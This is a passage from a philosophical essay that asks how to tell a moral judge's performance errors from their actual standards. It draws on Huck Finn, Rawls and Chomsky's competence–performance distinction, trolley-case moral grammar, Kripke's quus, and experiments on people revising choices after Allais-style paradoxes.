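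A defender of W can admit that Huck would have done worse by turning Jim in and still say that he would have improved in one respect, by applying his standards more faithfully. Bennett remarks that bad principles may be as hard to live up to as good ones, and living up to them takes skill. But it is true by definition that a more faithful judge is more faithful, so any metaethical view can accept this without conceding anything. On this weaker version of W, realists and expressivists agree only that the judge has got better at something, which need not be moral judgment.

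In *Procedural Moral Enhancement*, Schaefer and Savulescu (2016) propose to make people's moral judgments more reliable by improving capacities such as logic, factual knowledge, empathy and the avoidance of bias, without assuming much about which verdicts are correct. They raise Huck's case as an objection to their own proposal, since a better reasoner might have dismissed friendship as a bias and turned Jim in. They reply, in part, that more factual knowledge and empathy would help Huck, because he would learn that racist claims about natural inferiority are false and better appreciate what slavery would do to Jim. That is a good answer where bad standards rest on bad information, but some bad standards don't.

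Their other answer is that people who correct an inconsistency they notice give up a set of opinions that could not all be true, even if they are as likely to correct it in the wrong direction as in the right one. This gain is limited, because becoming consistent need not increase the expected number of right verdicts. Suppose a judge gives opposite verdicts on two cases that really are alike, so exactly one verdict is right. Once the judge makes them match, both are right or both are wrong, and if these outcomes are equally likely, the expected number of right verdicts is still one. Schaefer and Savulescu concede that coherence would do harm if people's corrections tended to go the wrong way, but they see no good reason to think they do.

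### Standards better than chance

A realist therefore has to ask how good the standards are. Suppose there is no systematic slip, the standards give the right verdict in a share p of cases, and noise reverses a share v of the verdicts in every kind of case. The noisy judge is right in

p(1 − v) + (1 − p)v

of cases and the noiseless judge in p, so removing the noise adds v(2p − 1). This is a gain exactly when p is above one half, that is, when the standards do better than a coin. With v = 0.3, a judge whose standards are right 80% of the time goes from 62% right verdicts to 80%. If the standards are right only 40% of the time, the judge goes from 46% to 40%.

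But people don't waver equally about everything. A judge might always follow their standards in the 80 cases out of 100 where the standards are right, but depart from them 31% of the time in the 20 where they are cruel. That judge gets about 86 cases right, while one who always follows the standards gets 80. So even when standards are much better than chance, noise can do more good than harm if the judge wavers mainly where the standards fail.

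There is no general reason to expect people to waver so conveniently. Bennett says that principles protect people from acting badly when they are angry, depressed or self-centred. He gives the example of a mother whose sick child screams at the sight of the doctor. If she follows her sympathy, the child goes without treatment. Even someone with appalling principles can be less dangerous for keeping them. Arpaly imagines an extremist, Ron, who thinks it wrong to kill members of his own people but not to kill anyone else. He would very much like to kill Tamara and refrains only because she is one of his own, so she would die if he failed to follow his principle.

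For realists, correcting a systematic slip raises the squared error by at most b², which happens when the slip had exactly cancelled the error in the standards. If the standards are nearly right, b² is small, so correcting a slip of any size can raise the squared error only slightly. Realists can keep a weaker version of W, that self-endorsed corrections usually help judges whose standards are close enough to the truth. Any one correction may still turn a right verdict into a wrong one.

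### Bad standards in plain view

Steadiness might also make bad standards easier to criticize. Edwards argued that a punishment should be as bad as the crime, that a crime against an infinitely excellent God is infinitely bad, and that eternal torment is therefore just, being "no more than infinite". A reader appalled by the conclusion can see which premises to question. Huck, by contrast, lapses without revising his principles. He gives up on trying to do right and decides to do "whichever come handiest at the time", but he never concludes that slavery is wrong. Clarke concludes from the novel that people need conscious deliberation to overcome wrongful moral assumptions.

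Lapses can start that deliberation too. Bennett recommends testing principles against sympathies, and cites the poet Wilfred Owen, whose experiences in the First World War turned him from an enthusiastic soldier into a near-pacifist. A judge who has learned to disregard every feeling that conflicts with a principle is less likely to find out that the principle is bad. Criticism also takes time and willing critics, and Jim would have been back in slavery in the meantime. This defence makes W a prediction that correcting slips leads to better standards in the long run, which may be true in some societies and false in others.

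Restricting W to judges with tolerable standards also leaves open who decides which standards are tolerable. Bennett observes that people cannot coherently call their current moral principles bad, although they can be sure that some of them could be improved. Schaefer and Savulescu think that thoroughgoing racists are rare today, so correcting people's biases by their own standards will seldom entrench racism. Holton quotes Twain's recollection that in the Missouri of his boyhood, no one within his hearing spoke against slavery and the local preachers taught that God approved of it. Twain's neighbours would have found one another's standards tolerable, and would have considered it an improvement if Huck had found the nerve to turn Jim in.

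## Competence and performance in language and in morals

The formula J = s + d separates what a judge's standards yield from what the judge says on a given day. This distinction comes from linguistics, and several philosophers and psychologists have tried to apply it to morals. In the Missouri of Twain's boyhood, for example, local standards supported slavery, so people could approve of it without misreading anything or being tired, and a careful, rested neighbour would have approved of it most reliably.

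### A grammatical sentence that listeners cannot follow

A speaker can add a relative clause to "The nurse has resigned" to specify which nurse: "The nurse who the surgeon trained has resigned." By the same rule, the speaker can add another clause to specify which surgeon: "The nurse who the surgeon who the patient sued trained has resigned." Most listeners get lost in that sentence, but with time and a pencil they can work out that the patient sued the surgeon, the surgeon trained the nurse, and the nurse resigned.

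The linguist Noam Chomsky, in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), uses a sentence of this shape to distinguish acceptability from grammaticality. A sentence is acceptable if people find it natural and understand it at once, without pencil and paper. It is grammatical if the rules of the language give it a structure and an interpretation. The nurse sentence is grammatical but not acceptable. Listeners have to keep the nurse and the surgeon in mind, without yet having a verb for either, while they find out what the patient did. The number of clauses doesn't explain the difficulty, since "this is the cat that caught the rat that stole the cheese" also has two relative clauses and is easy to understand. Chomsky attributes the difficulty to the limits of memory and suggests, more tentatively, that the mind may find it hard to start analysing one relative clause while still analysing another.

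Competence, in Chomsky's sense, is a speaker's knowledge of the language, and performance is the use of that knowledge on actual occasions. A grammar describes an ideal speaker who is unaffected by memory limits, distraction and shifts of attention, and who makes no errors, "random or characteristic", in applying the rules. In a moral judge's performance error, the random part is noise and the characteristic part is the systematic slip.

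Speakers usually can't state the rules they follow, and may get them wrong when they try. *Reviving Rawls' Linguistic Analogy* (Hauser, Young and Cushman, 2006) gives the example of children who say "Frank's foolish" but never "Frank is more foolish than Joe's", although no one teaches them the difference. Linguists therefore have to infer competence from performance, including people's judgments about which sentences sound right.

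### Rawls on which verdicts to trust

The philosopher John Rawls was working on a similar problem before Chomsky's book appeared. His 1951 article "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics" describes a competent moral judge, using "competent" in its everyday sense of "qualified". Such a judge has at least average intelligence, knows what a normally informed person knows about the world, reasons with an open mind, and has a sympathetic understanding of the interests at stake. Rawls defined the judge by these qualities because defining the judge by particular verdicts would have made the procedure circular. He then looked for principles to account for the considered judgments of such people. Mikhail (2011) observes in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function* that in 1951 Rawls modeled this work on the study of inductive logic.

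Twenty years later, Rawls compared moral theory with grammar in *A Theory of Justice* (1971; revised edition, Rawls, 1999). He starts from the fact that people can judge a potentially infinite variety of things to be just or unjust, and provisionally treats moral theory as an attempt to describe this capacity. The theorist needs principles, not just a list of someone's verdicts. Given the person's factual beliefs, the principles would lead to the same verdicts if he or she applied them conscientiously and intelligently. Linguists want similar principles for a native speaker's sense of which sentences are well formed, and their theories go far beyond the rules that speakers can recite. Rawls expects moral theory to go far beyond the rules people can recite too, and thinks it may eventually need fairly sophisticated mathematics.

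The evidence for such a theory consists of considered judgments, in which people's moral capacities are most likely to be "displayed without distortion". Rawls discards judgments that people make with hesitation or little confidence, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain one way or the other. He also presumes that the judge has the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide correctly. This excludes hasty judgments too, though he doesn't list them, because a judge in a hurry lacks the opportunity.

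Some of these conditions may exclude more than performance errors:

| Rawls leaves out verdicts that people give | Performance errors this removes | Standards it may also remove |
|---|---|---|
| When upset or frightened | A foul mood that lowers every score | Pity or anger that the judge trusts as a guide |
| Without the opportunity to decide well | Lines skimmed in a hurry | Few, unless the judge trusts first impressions |
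| With hesitation or little confidence | Guesses about a file the judge hasn't understood | Standards that really do conflict |
| When they stand to gain | The unnoticed pull of a favour | A conviction that one's own interests come first |

Suppose the hospital committee member's brother needs a kidney. If the member thinks relatives should get no priority, giving the brother five extra points is a performance error. But if the member sincerely believes that people may put their own family first, the extra points follow from the member's standards, and a theorist who leaves them out will describe those standards wrongly. Street's creature that values only its own survival is a more extreme case. It stands to gain or lose by every verdict it gives, so Rawls's condition would leave the theorist with no evidence about it.

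Rawls gives the condition because such verdicts may reflect "an excessive attention to our own interests". Whether attention to one's own interests is excessive is a moral question, and facts about a judge's memory or mood can't settle it. Linguists don't face this problem. A linguist who favors a theory may start to hear sentences in ways that support it, but nobody's grammar makes a sentence well formed because that benefits the speaker. Linguists can therefore exclude self-interested judgments about sentences without ever excluding part of a language.

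The conditions also work badly in Huck Finn's case. He was upset and torn when he lied to the slave hunters, so a theorist who followed Rawls would ignore the lie and reconstruct Huck's sense of justice from his calmer opinions about stealing. If Arpaly reads the novel correctly, the theorist would discard the best evidence that Huck had noticed what mattered.

### Inferring rules from trolley cases

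Mikhail, the philosopher Susan Dwyer and the psychologists Hauser, Young and Cushman have developed Rawls's comparison into a research programme, often called moral grammar. *The Linguistic Analogy* (Dwyer, Huebner and Hauser, 2010) describes its hypothesis that a small set of implicit rules and structures underlies people's seemingly unlimited capacity to make moral judgments. On this account, a moral competence is a largely unconscious system of rules, concepts and principles with an innate basis. Hauser and his co-authors allow that cultures may differ, as languages do. For instance, all cultures might prohibit killing but allow different exceptions.

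Martin (2012), in *Against the Linguistic Analogy*, describes Mikhail's version in detail before criticising it. In this version, people who hear about a case unconsciously work out the order of events, then what caused what, then which effects were good or bad, and then whether the agent intended each effect as an end, as a means or not at all. They then apply moral rules to this description, also unconsciously. The rules include prohibitions on intentional killing and on battery (harmful or offensive contact without consent), a duty to rescue others when that is easy and safe, and the principle of double effect. This principle can permit a normally forbidden act if the agent intends the good effects but not the bad ones, the good effects outweigh the bad, and no morally preferable alternative exists.

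Mikhail's evidence for these rules comes from trolley cases, in which a runaway train will kill five people unless someone intervenes. Martin concentrates on four of them.

| Case | How someone could save the five | Verdict of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Turn the train onto a side track, where it will kill one person | Permissible (nearly 90%) |
| Footbridge | Push a large stranger off a bridge to stop the train | Impermissible (nearly 90%) |
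| Loop Track | Turn the train onto a loop, where hitting a man will slow it down | Impermissible (52%) |
| Man-in-Front | Turn the train onto a loop, where hitting a heavy object will slow it down but kill a man standing in front | Permissible (62%) |

In every case one person dies and five live, so people who only counted lives would answer all four alike. Mikhail infers that people distinguish harm that serves as a means from harm that is a side effect. On the footbridge, the rescuer commits battery to stop the train. In Bystander, the plan would work just as well if the man on the side track weren't there. The two loop cases isolate the distinction, because the switch, the tracks and the number of deaths are the same in both. In Loop Track, the man's body slows the train, while in Man-in-Front a heavy object does.

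Mikhail counts a judgment as evidence of competence only if it is spontaneous, stable, impartial, certain, and hard to dislodge by argument. These criteria go back to Rawls's 1950 doctoral thesis. A judgment that doesn't meet them probably contains a performance error. Such errors can come from emotional stress, self-interest, confusion, physical discomfort, or a needlessly complicated description of the case.

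This competence is narrower than a judge's standards because it covers only spontaneous judgments. Mikhail is concerned with verdicts that people reach without consciously applying any principle, whereas the careful review that fixes the committee member's s may take an hour and much explicit reasoning. Hauser, Young and Cushman acknowledge that such verdicts can't be the whole of moral judgment, because on issues like stem-cell research most people have no ready intuitions and must learn the details and think them through.

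They also consider a strong and a weak hypothesis about emotion. On the strong hypothesis, people analyse the causes and consequences of an act and reach a verdict before they feel any emotion. Switching off the brain's emotional circuits would leave a person's moral judgments normal and impair only their behaviour. Emotion would then belong to performance, and Huck's fellow-feeling for Jim couldn't be part of his moral competence, even if it were among the concerns by which he judges himself. On the weak hypothesis, the analysis still comes first, but emotion or reasoning may then help produce the verdict.

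### Can everyone be wrong?

Thomas Nagel, reviewing Rawls's book in 1973, objected that morality differs crucially from grammar because ordinary people can agree in condemning something that isn't wrong, whereas whatever native speakers of English agree on is English.

Mikhail replies that Nagel overlooks the distinction between competence and performance in both linguistics and moral theory. Rawls counts only the judgments people make under good conditions, not everything they agree on. Linguists don't simply defer to agreement either. Listeners agree that the nurse sentence sounds terrible, but it is good English according to the best theory of the rules they have mastered. In both fields, which agreements count as evidence depends partly on the theory.

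This reply corrects Nagel's statement about English but does not answer his objection. Chomsky requires linguists to test any procedure for identifying grammatical sentences against the native speaker's tacit knowledge, and he recognises no higher authority. Nagel could therefore say that competent speakers' shared rules determine what is English, but that people's shared moral rules may condemn something innocent. Twain's neighbours agreed about slavery when they were calm, sure of themselves and under no pressure. Hauser, Young and Cushman write that the code of honour in the American South once called on a husband who caught his wife in adultery to kill her. If cultures differ morally as languages do, a husband who judged the killing to be his duty showed full competence in his culture's moral grammar.

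R. M. Hare and Peter Singer raised the related objection that describing people's moral judgments gives nobody a reason to follow them. Hare thought Rawls was doing a kind of moral anthropology. Singer imagined two societies with different considered judgments. If a moral theory is valid because it fits such judgments, a different theory may be valid for each society, and neither society can be wrong.

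Rawls doesn't think a good fit is enough. He accepts that a curve could represent how someone balances competing principles and predict their verdicts. A curve fitted to the committee member's scores, for example, might show how many years of life the member trades against one dependent child. But if nobody can give ethical grounds for the weights, Rawls says, rational discussion ends, leaving "but half a conception" of justice.

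The other half is an argument for the principles. As Mikhail explains, Rawls had divided ethical theory into explication and justification as early as 1950, and *A Theory of Justice* justifies its principles by a hypothetical contract. In this contract, people choose principles for their society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they are, what talents they have or what they want from life. If they would choose a principle, that is a reason to accept it, whether or not it already fits anyone's intuitions.

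That answers Hare better than it answers Singer, because Rawls also uses considered judgments to decide how to describe the contract. He adjusts the judgments and the description until they agree, a state he calls reflective equilibrium. People with different considered judgments might therefore reach a different contract. *A Theory of Justice?*, by Pettit, similarly argues that the choice Rawls attributes to his contractors reflects an upbringing typical of Western democracies. Pettit finds the theory useful as a systematic account of one sense of justice, but not as a universal theory.

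### Where competence could settle correctness

In language, speakers' competence determines what is correct, so there are no facts about correct English that all its competent speakers could be getting wrong. Relativists can say much the same about morals, whether they tie moral truth to a person's standards or to a group's. Those who tie it to a group's will accept Singer's description of the two societies, much as a linguist accepts that two dialects differ without either being mistaken.

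Street can agree that competence settles correctness, but only if the unconscious rule would withstand scrutiny from the person's other judgments. Someone who learns that their verdicts on the loop cases depend on whether a body or a heavy object slows the train may decide that this is a silly thing to care about. Hauser, Young and Cushman suggest that morals may differ from language here. Knowing the abstract rules of syntax doesn't change how even distinguished linguists talk, but people who discover their moral principles may start to reason with them. As the loop example suggests, they may also reject them.

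Among other constructivists, Korsgaard ties correctness to what anyone who values anything is committed to, and Rawls ties it to the principles people would choose behind the veil of ignorance. Considered judgments help philosophers describe that choice properly, but they don't make the chosen principles right.

For realists, competence doesn't determine which moral judgments are correct, so eyesight is a better comparison than grammar. Two equal lines look unequal to nearly everyone with healthy eyesight when the arrowheads at their ends point in opposite directions. This happens even when people are rested and careful, but a ruler shows that the lines are equal. A realist can likewise trust moral competence as evidence and still think that it misleads everyone about some cases. In the notation used for Huck, such an error is part of b, the gap between the standards and the truth, so removing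 every performance error would not correct it.

Expressivists can't identify correctness with competence either, though for a different reason. Describing someone's moral grammar is psychology and expresses no approval. Blackburn could have a complete account of the rules behind Caligula's verdicts and condemn every one of them. Expressivists can also ask whether their own competence is as good as it might be. An error theorist can describe moral competence without supposing that any of the verdicts it yields is true, just as an anthropologist might describe an expert's command of tapu.

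The views can still share the distinction. A realist and a relativist can agree that a verdict came from tiredness and not from the judge's standards, and so agree about how faithful it was to those standards, while disagreeing about what the standards are worth.

### When every counterexample is a slip

Agreement about faithfulness requires a way to find out what a judge's competence is, and the moral programme is less able to do this than linguistics, on which it is modelled. If double effect is part of everyone's moral grammar, 48% of the answers to Loop Track and 38% of those to Man-in-Front were wrong by the respondents' own rules. Performance errors may be that common, but the percentages would be the same if a large minority had different rules.

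Martin points to other patterns that Mikhail's rules don't explain. Men and women differ in some of their verdicts, and people favour the young, their relatives and members of their own group. Martin concludes that either Mikhail is wrong about what the moral grammar contains or a grammar of this kind is the wrong model. A defender could reply that these patterns are performance errors too. That reply is particularly easy to make about favouritism towards relatives, because Mikhail treats impartiality as one mark of a considered judgment. But a theorist who discards verdicts that show partiality before looking for the rules will never find a rule that permits it, even if many people follow one.

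Martin reports that some thinkers, including the philosopher Shaun Nichols, deny that people have an innate moral faculty and trace moral judgment to psychological mechanisms that also serve other purposes. If they are right, people may well acquire different moral rules, and some of the respondents who approved of diverting the train in Loop Track may have been applying their own rules correctly. Counting their answers as errors because they conflict with a universal moral grammar would assume that such a grammar exists, which is the point in dispute.

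The programme makes some predictions that could fail. Dwyer and her colleagues predict that context will have little effect on people's moral judgments. If the order of the cases or the respondents' mood substantially changed their verdicts, that would count against them, unless they attributed those changes to performance as well. A programme can also be useful without being right about everything. *Reviving Rawls's linguistic analogy inside and out*, a reply to Hauser, Young and Cushman, holds that the analogy could be an important guide to research even if it proves weak. Any theory would need to explain the contrast between Bystander and Footbridge.

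Mikhail holds that a theory of moral performance has to wait until the theory of competence is complete, and until then very little limits what he can call a performance error. Chomsky also gives priority to competence, but he could point to memory, which psychologists can study without any theory of English and which explains why a clause can cause trouble in the middle of a sentence but not at the end. Listeners who work through the nurse sentence on paper also come to see for themselves that it is well formed. The closest equivalent in the trolley cases would be a night's rest, a clear diagram and time to think. If people who approve of diverting the train in Loop Track still approve of it after that, the only basis for calling their judgment a mistake is the theory itself.

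## Telling a slip from a different standard

People who approve of diverting the train in Loop Track may be misapplying the principle of double effect, or they may be correctly applying some other rule. The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a similar doubt about addition in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). In one version of the problem, someone who has never added a number as large as 57 answers 5 to 68 + 57. The obvious explanation is a mistake in addition, but this person may always have used "plus" for a different function, which Kripke calls quus. Quus gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57, and 5 in every other case. All the person's earlier sums fit both functions, so we can't tell from them whether 5 is a mistake in addition or the correct answer for quus.

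Kripke argues that we can't settle the matter by asking how the person is disposed to answer other sums, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 115 to 68 + 57. If people mean whatever function matches the answers they are disposed to give, this person is calculating a carry-free function perfectly, and nobody could ever be disposed to add badly. Counting only the answers the person would give when not making a mistake doesn't help, because to pick those out we would already have to know which function the person means.

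The hospital committee faces a moral version of this problem. Suppose a member scores smokers like everyone else in the morning but marks them down six points late in the day. Let s and d now stand for only the part of the score that depends on smoking.

| What might be going on | Morning (s + d) | Evening (s + d) |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking doesn't count by the member's standards, and tiredness makes the member harsh | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 − 6 = −6 |
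| Smoking does count, and during the day the member holds back | −6 + 6 = 0 | −6 + 0 = −6 |

The scores are the same either way, but the corrections are opposite. If the penalty is a slip, the member should raise the evening scores. If it is a standard that the member usually suppresses, perhaps because colleagues disapprove of it, the member should lower the morning scores.

Kripke draws the sceptical conclusion that no fact about a person considered alone settles whether they mean plus or quus. He suggests that we say people mean plus when their answers agree well enough with their community's. Applying this to moral standards would be a mistake, because a lone opponent of slavery in Twain's Missouri would then count as repeatedly misapplying the local rules. It is more useful to assume that the committee member has standards and to look for evidence of what they are.

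### Signs of a slip

In 2000 the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West listed four explanations for answers that depart from the norm an experimenter has in mind. People may make a performance error, meaning a passing lapse. They may lack the mental capacity to follow the norm. The experimenter may be applying the wrong norm, or people may understand the task differently from the experimenter. A colleague who objects to the evening scores has to consider all four. The member may be tired, or may be unable to weigh smoking properly along with everything else in a thick file. The colleague may be wrong to think that smoking shouldn't count. Or the member may think that the committee wants an estimate of how long the kidney will last, and that smoking shortens the kidney's life.

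Passing lapses should show little pattern, and Stanovich and West used this to test whether lapses explain most wrong answers to reasoning problems. They found that people who did badly on one problem tended to do badly on others, which wouldn't be expected if lapses were the main cause. People with more cognitive ability also did better on many of the problems. But an error with a pattern can still be a slip. The evening penalty always pushes the same way, and tiredness could cause it. Random variation doesn't prove a slip either, since a member with no settled view about smoking might penalize it on some days and not on others without departing from any standard.

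A better sign might be that the penalty disappears when the member judges under better conditions, such as after a night's sleep. However, it is hard to say which conditions are better without assuming an answer. Sleep makes people more careful, but it may also make them better at hiding opinions their colleagues dislike. If the member miscopies more ages in the evening, that is independent evidence that evenings are bad for applying any standard. It still doesn't decide between the two rows of the table, because a tired person may both misjudge files and forget to be discreet.

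The member's other verdicts can help more. If the member also marks down heavy drinkers and people who ignored medical advice, and does so in the morning, the penalty for smoking looks like part of a standard about responsibility for one's own illness. If the member marks down neither group and penalizes smokers only after a long day, a slip is more likely. This evidence is limited because people's moral standards are not always simple. Quus fits all of a person's past sums, and we prefer plus partly because it is simpler, but a member whose father died of lung cancer may have a sincere conviction about smoking that fits nothing else he or she believes.

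A simpler test might be to show the member the scores and ask. *Norm Conflicts and Conditionals*, by Skovgaard-Olsen, Kellen and colleagues, reports that Tversky and Kahneman adopted such a rule in 1983 for errors about probability. They called an answer a fallacy only if the people who gave it would accept, after a suitable explanation, that they had made a conceptual error they had the competence to avoid. Most of the evidence on whether people do accept that they made such an error comes from gambles, where experimenters can state the standards exactly.

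### Savage's second thoughts

Savage's reply to Allais is the best-known example of someone rejecting their own answer after reconsidering it. Allais offered him two choices. The first was between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second was between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2,500,000. Savage preferred the certain $500,000 in the first choice and the 10% chance of $2,500,000 in the second. Dietrich and colleagues recount that he later imagined the same gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets.

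| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| First choice, risky | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Second choice, safer | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Second choice, riskier | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under both options, so Savage set them aside. On the remaining eleven tickets, the two choices are identical. He asked himself whether he would give up a gift of $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2,500,000. He found he wouldn't, and switched to the safer option in the second choice.

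Savage admitted that he still felt "an intuitive attraction" to his original answers. Dietrich and colleagues suggest that each way of presenting the second choice draws attention to a different comparison. Someone who thinks in percentages compares a 90% chance of winning nothing with an 89% chance, and the difference looks trivial. Someone who thinks about the first eleven tickets compares a small chance of winning nothing with no chance of it, and the difference looks large. Savage never explains why the ticket presentation is better, and Dietrich and colleagues find nothing in his account to suggest that he reasoned his way to approving of one preference and not the other. An observer who knew only that his answers clashed could not have predicted which one he would call the error.

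Other people have read much the same argument and kept their answers. In 1974 the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleague Tversky had 29 people make hypothetical choices like these, read an argument for the answers they had not given, and choose again. In the final round, 17 of the 29 chose as Savage first had. A different group rated the arguments before making any choices. They tended to rate Allais's argument higher but to choose as Savage recommended. The order of the steps in a review may therefore affect which answer people keep.

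That sample was small and nobody stood to win anything, but a similar test with 147 people and real money had a similar result. At first 60 people broke Savage's axiom, and 61 did after reading an argument against their own answers. Of the 60 who had broken it, 32 obeyed it after reading Savage's argument, but 33 of the 87 who had obeyed it now broke it, nearly all in the way Allais defended. If changing an answer on review shows that the original answer was a slip, then more than a third of the people who first obeyed the axiom did so by mistake.

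The experiment also gives some support to asking people. People can break the axiom in two directions, and Allais's argument supports only one. Both were about equally common at first, but in the second round 50 people broke the axiom in Allais's direction and only 11 in the other. People seem more willing to give up a choice when they can find no reason for it, although the experimenters had supplied reasons for only one direction.

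### Rules that people accept in advance

In these experiments, people could have changed their answers out of deference to an expert's argument. Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to avoid this by confronting people with rules they had already accepted. Their 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates, could have a later choice determined by a rule or make it themselves. Under transitivity, for example, anyone who has chosen A over B and B over C is given A over C. On average, about 85% of subjects accepted each of the six standard rules, while only about 10% accepted opposite rules, such as one that would give them C over A in that case. Subjects who had accepted a standard rule were no better at following it than those who had declined it. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had declined, a difference that could be due to chance.

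Subjects then reviewed the conflicts between their choices and the rules they had accepted, but didn't have to resolve them.

| Response to a conflict | Standard rules (468 conflicts) | Opposite rules (124 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict | 37% | 33% |
| Changed the choices and dropped the rule, or changed them and still broke it | 3% | 11% |

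When people resolved a conflict between a choice and a rule, they usually revised the choice if the rule was sensible and the rule if it was silly, as we would expect if they were comparing both with their own standards rather than just obeying rules. But they left more than a third of the conflicts with standard rules unchanged, and it is hard to tell whether they were standing by their choices or had lost patience. In a version where keeping a choice for oneself cost a dollar, the share of conflicts left alone rose from 33% at the first opportunity to revise to 65% at the last, which suggests that tired people can also slip during the review.

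An online experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck with 500 people had less encouraging results, though it tested only independence, a rule closely related to the axiom that Savage's answers broke. People changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts, and changed them to fit its opposite just as often. People who did well on trick questions that invite a quick wrong answer were about as likely to drop independence (30%) as to change their choices (27%). Those who did badly were about twice as likely to change their choices (36%) as to drop the rule (17%). If everyone held independence as a standard and some people were too hasty to apply it, the more reflective group should have been more willing to change their choices.

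Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one rule at a time. People clearly preferred to fit their choices to the standard rule, rather than to its opposite, for only two of the six rules. These were transitivity and the rule that someone who picks coffee from coffee, tea and juice should still pick coffee when the juice runs out. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the coffee rule, with smaller effects. The lack of a clear result for some other rules may be weak evidence about people's standards. In the laboratory, for instance, people repaired 79% of their violations of a rule that requires them to make the same choice again, but there were only seven conflicts with its opposite to compare.

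The format of the review also matters. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) left out silly rules because they suspected that including them makes the standard rules look better than they are. They chose gambles where people might have a reason to break a rule, and let everyone revise all their choices, even if nothing conflicted. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up both obeying the rule and endorsing it, and as intentional if the person ended up doing neither. About 70% of the violations they could classify were intentional and 30% were mistakes.

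One of their examples shows what such a reason could be. A number from 1 to 100 decides what each lottery pays:

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries offer a 20% chance of €30, but Lottery 1 offers a 42% chance of €9 and Lottery 2 only a 38% chance. Under the rule of dominance, which rules out taking worse odds of the same prizes, everyone should choose Lottery 1. But someone who chooses it has a one in five chance of getting nothing and learning that the other lottery would have paid €30. A person who wants to avoid that regret can choose Lottery 2 without having misread anything, though they look careless to an observer who knows only the odds.

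### Finding the standard first

In all these experiments the researchers picked the rules in advance, and people could accept or reject them. Skovgaard-Olsen and colleagues think psychologists should first find out which norm a person holds, and count an answer as an error only if it violates that norm. They illustrate the danger of assuming a norm with Wason's selection task, in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to test an "if ... then" rule. Only about 10% of people solved the original version as its inventor intended. Later theorists proposed other accounts of the task, under which most of the supposedly wrong answers were reasonable.

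Skovgaard-Olsen and colleagues studied what people mean by "if". On one theory, anyone who believes that A and C are both true should also accept "if A, then C". A rival theory also requires that A be a reason for C, so "if Paris is in France, then kidneys filter blood" is a bad thing to say even though both parts are true. Participants judged two peers who had given incompatible answers and argued for them. They decided which peer had argued worse, penalized that peer, and assigned him or her the burden of proof. The researchers used this method instead of just asking people which theory they preferred, because people are often wrong about what leads them to an answer and make up reasons afterwards. They took the participants' criticism as a commitment to a norm, on the principle that people are answerable to the norms by which they criticize others. They then checked each group against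 its own norm and found an apparent reasoning error in one group when people moved from "A and C" to "if A, then C".

The hospital could try the same method by having the member read the arguments of two colleagues, one who deducts points for smoking and one who doesn't, and decide which of them has to justify the practice. If the member criticizes the one who deducts points, then the evening penalty is a mistake by the member's own norm. The method can still fail if the member hides an unpopular opinion, because the member may criticize a colleague for saying aloud what the member privately thinks. Repeating the exercise late in the evening might help, but a member who then sided with the stricter colleague could still be either tired or expressing a sincere view.

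Skovgaard-Olsen and colleagues start from a principle of charity, which says that researchers should by default interpret people as rational when the data allow more than one interpretation. In 1981, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen went further and argued that no experiment could show human competence in reasoning to be irrational. He said that theorists justify norms of reasoning by appeal to what people find intuitively right on reflection, and use the same intuitions to describe people's competence. On his view, competence therefore can't conflict with the norms, and every departure from them must have another cause, such as a lapse, ignorance or a misunderstanding.

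Cohen's conclusion is close to a definition when applied to faithfulness, since a judge's own standards are what the judge's verdicts may be unfaithful to. A moral realist will reject it when applied to accuracy, because people's moral intuitions may all be wrong, which is also why Nagel rejected the comparison with grammar. Either way, the conclusion is of little use to the hospital. It implies that the member's competence is in order by the member's own standards, but it does not establish whether that competence includes a penalty for smoking.

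### Ten factors at once

Limited capacity is harder to classify than tiredness because the judge is never free of it. Suppose the member thinks ten features of a patient matter. The three most important are worth up to 60 points in total, and the other seven up to 40. The member can keep only three features in mind and always uses the top three. One patient, Ana, earns 45 points on those three and 10 on the rest, for a total of 55. Another, Ben, earns 40 and 22, for a total of 62. The member ranks Ana above Ben every time, morning or evening.

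This error is systematic. Pencil and paper will correct it, though sleep won't, just as they help listeners follow the sentence about the nurse and the surgeon. If the member fills in a score sheet, sees the totals and agrees that Ben should come first, the original ranking was a slip by the member's own standards. Skovgaard-Olsen and colleagues take a similar view of people who judge "A and B" more probable than A alone. Such people may lack the memory or time to do better, and may not care much, but anyone who sets out to assign probabilities is committed to treating that answer as an error.

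But a score sheet can also create standards that weren't there before. The member may believe that dependent children and years on dialysis both matter without ever having decided how much of one outweighs the other. Writing down a number for each settles a question that the member's standards had left open, so the old ranking could not have got it wrong. The features may also affect one another. Missed appointments may count for less if the patient was ill or lived far away. Ten features make 45 pairs, and a sheet that only adds up points leaves out any interactions between them. A member who objects to the total may have noticed something the sheet leaves out.

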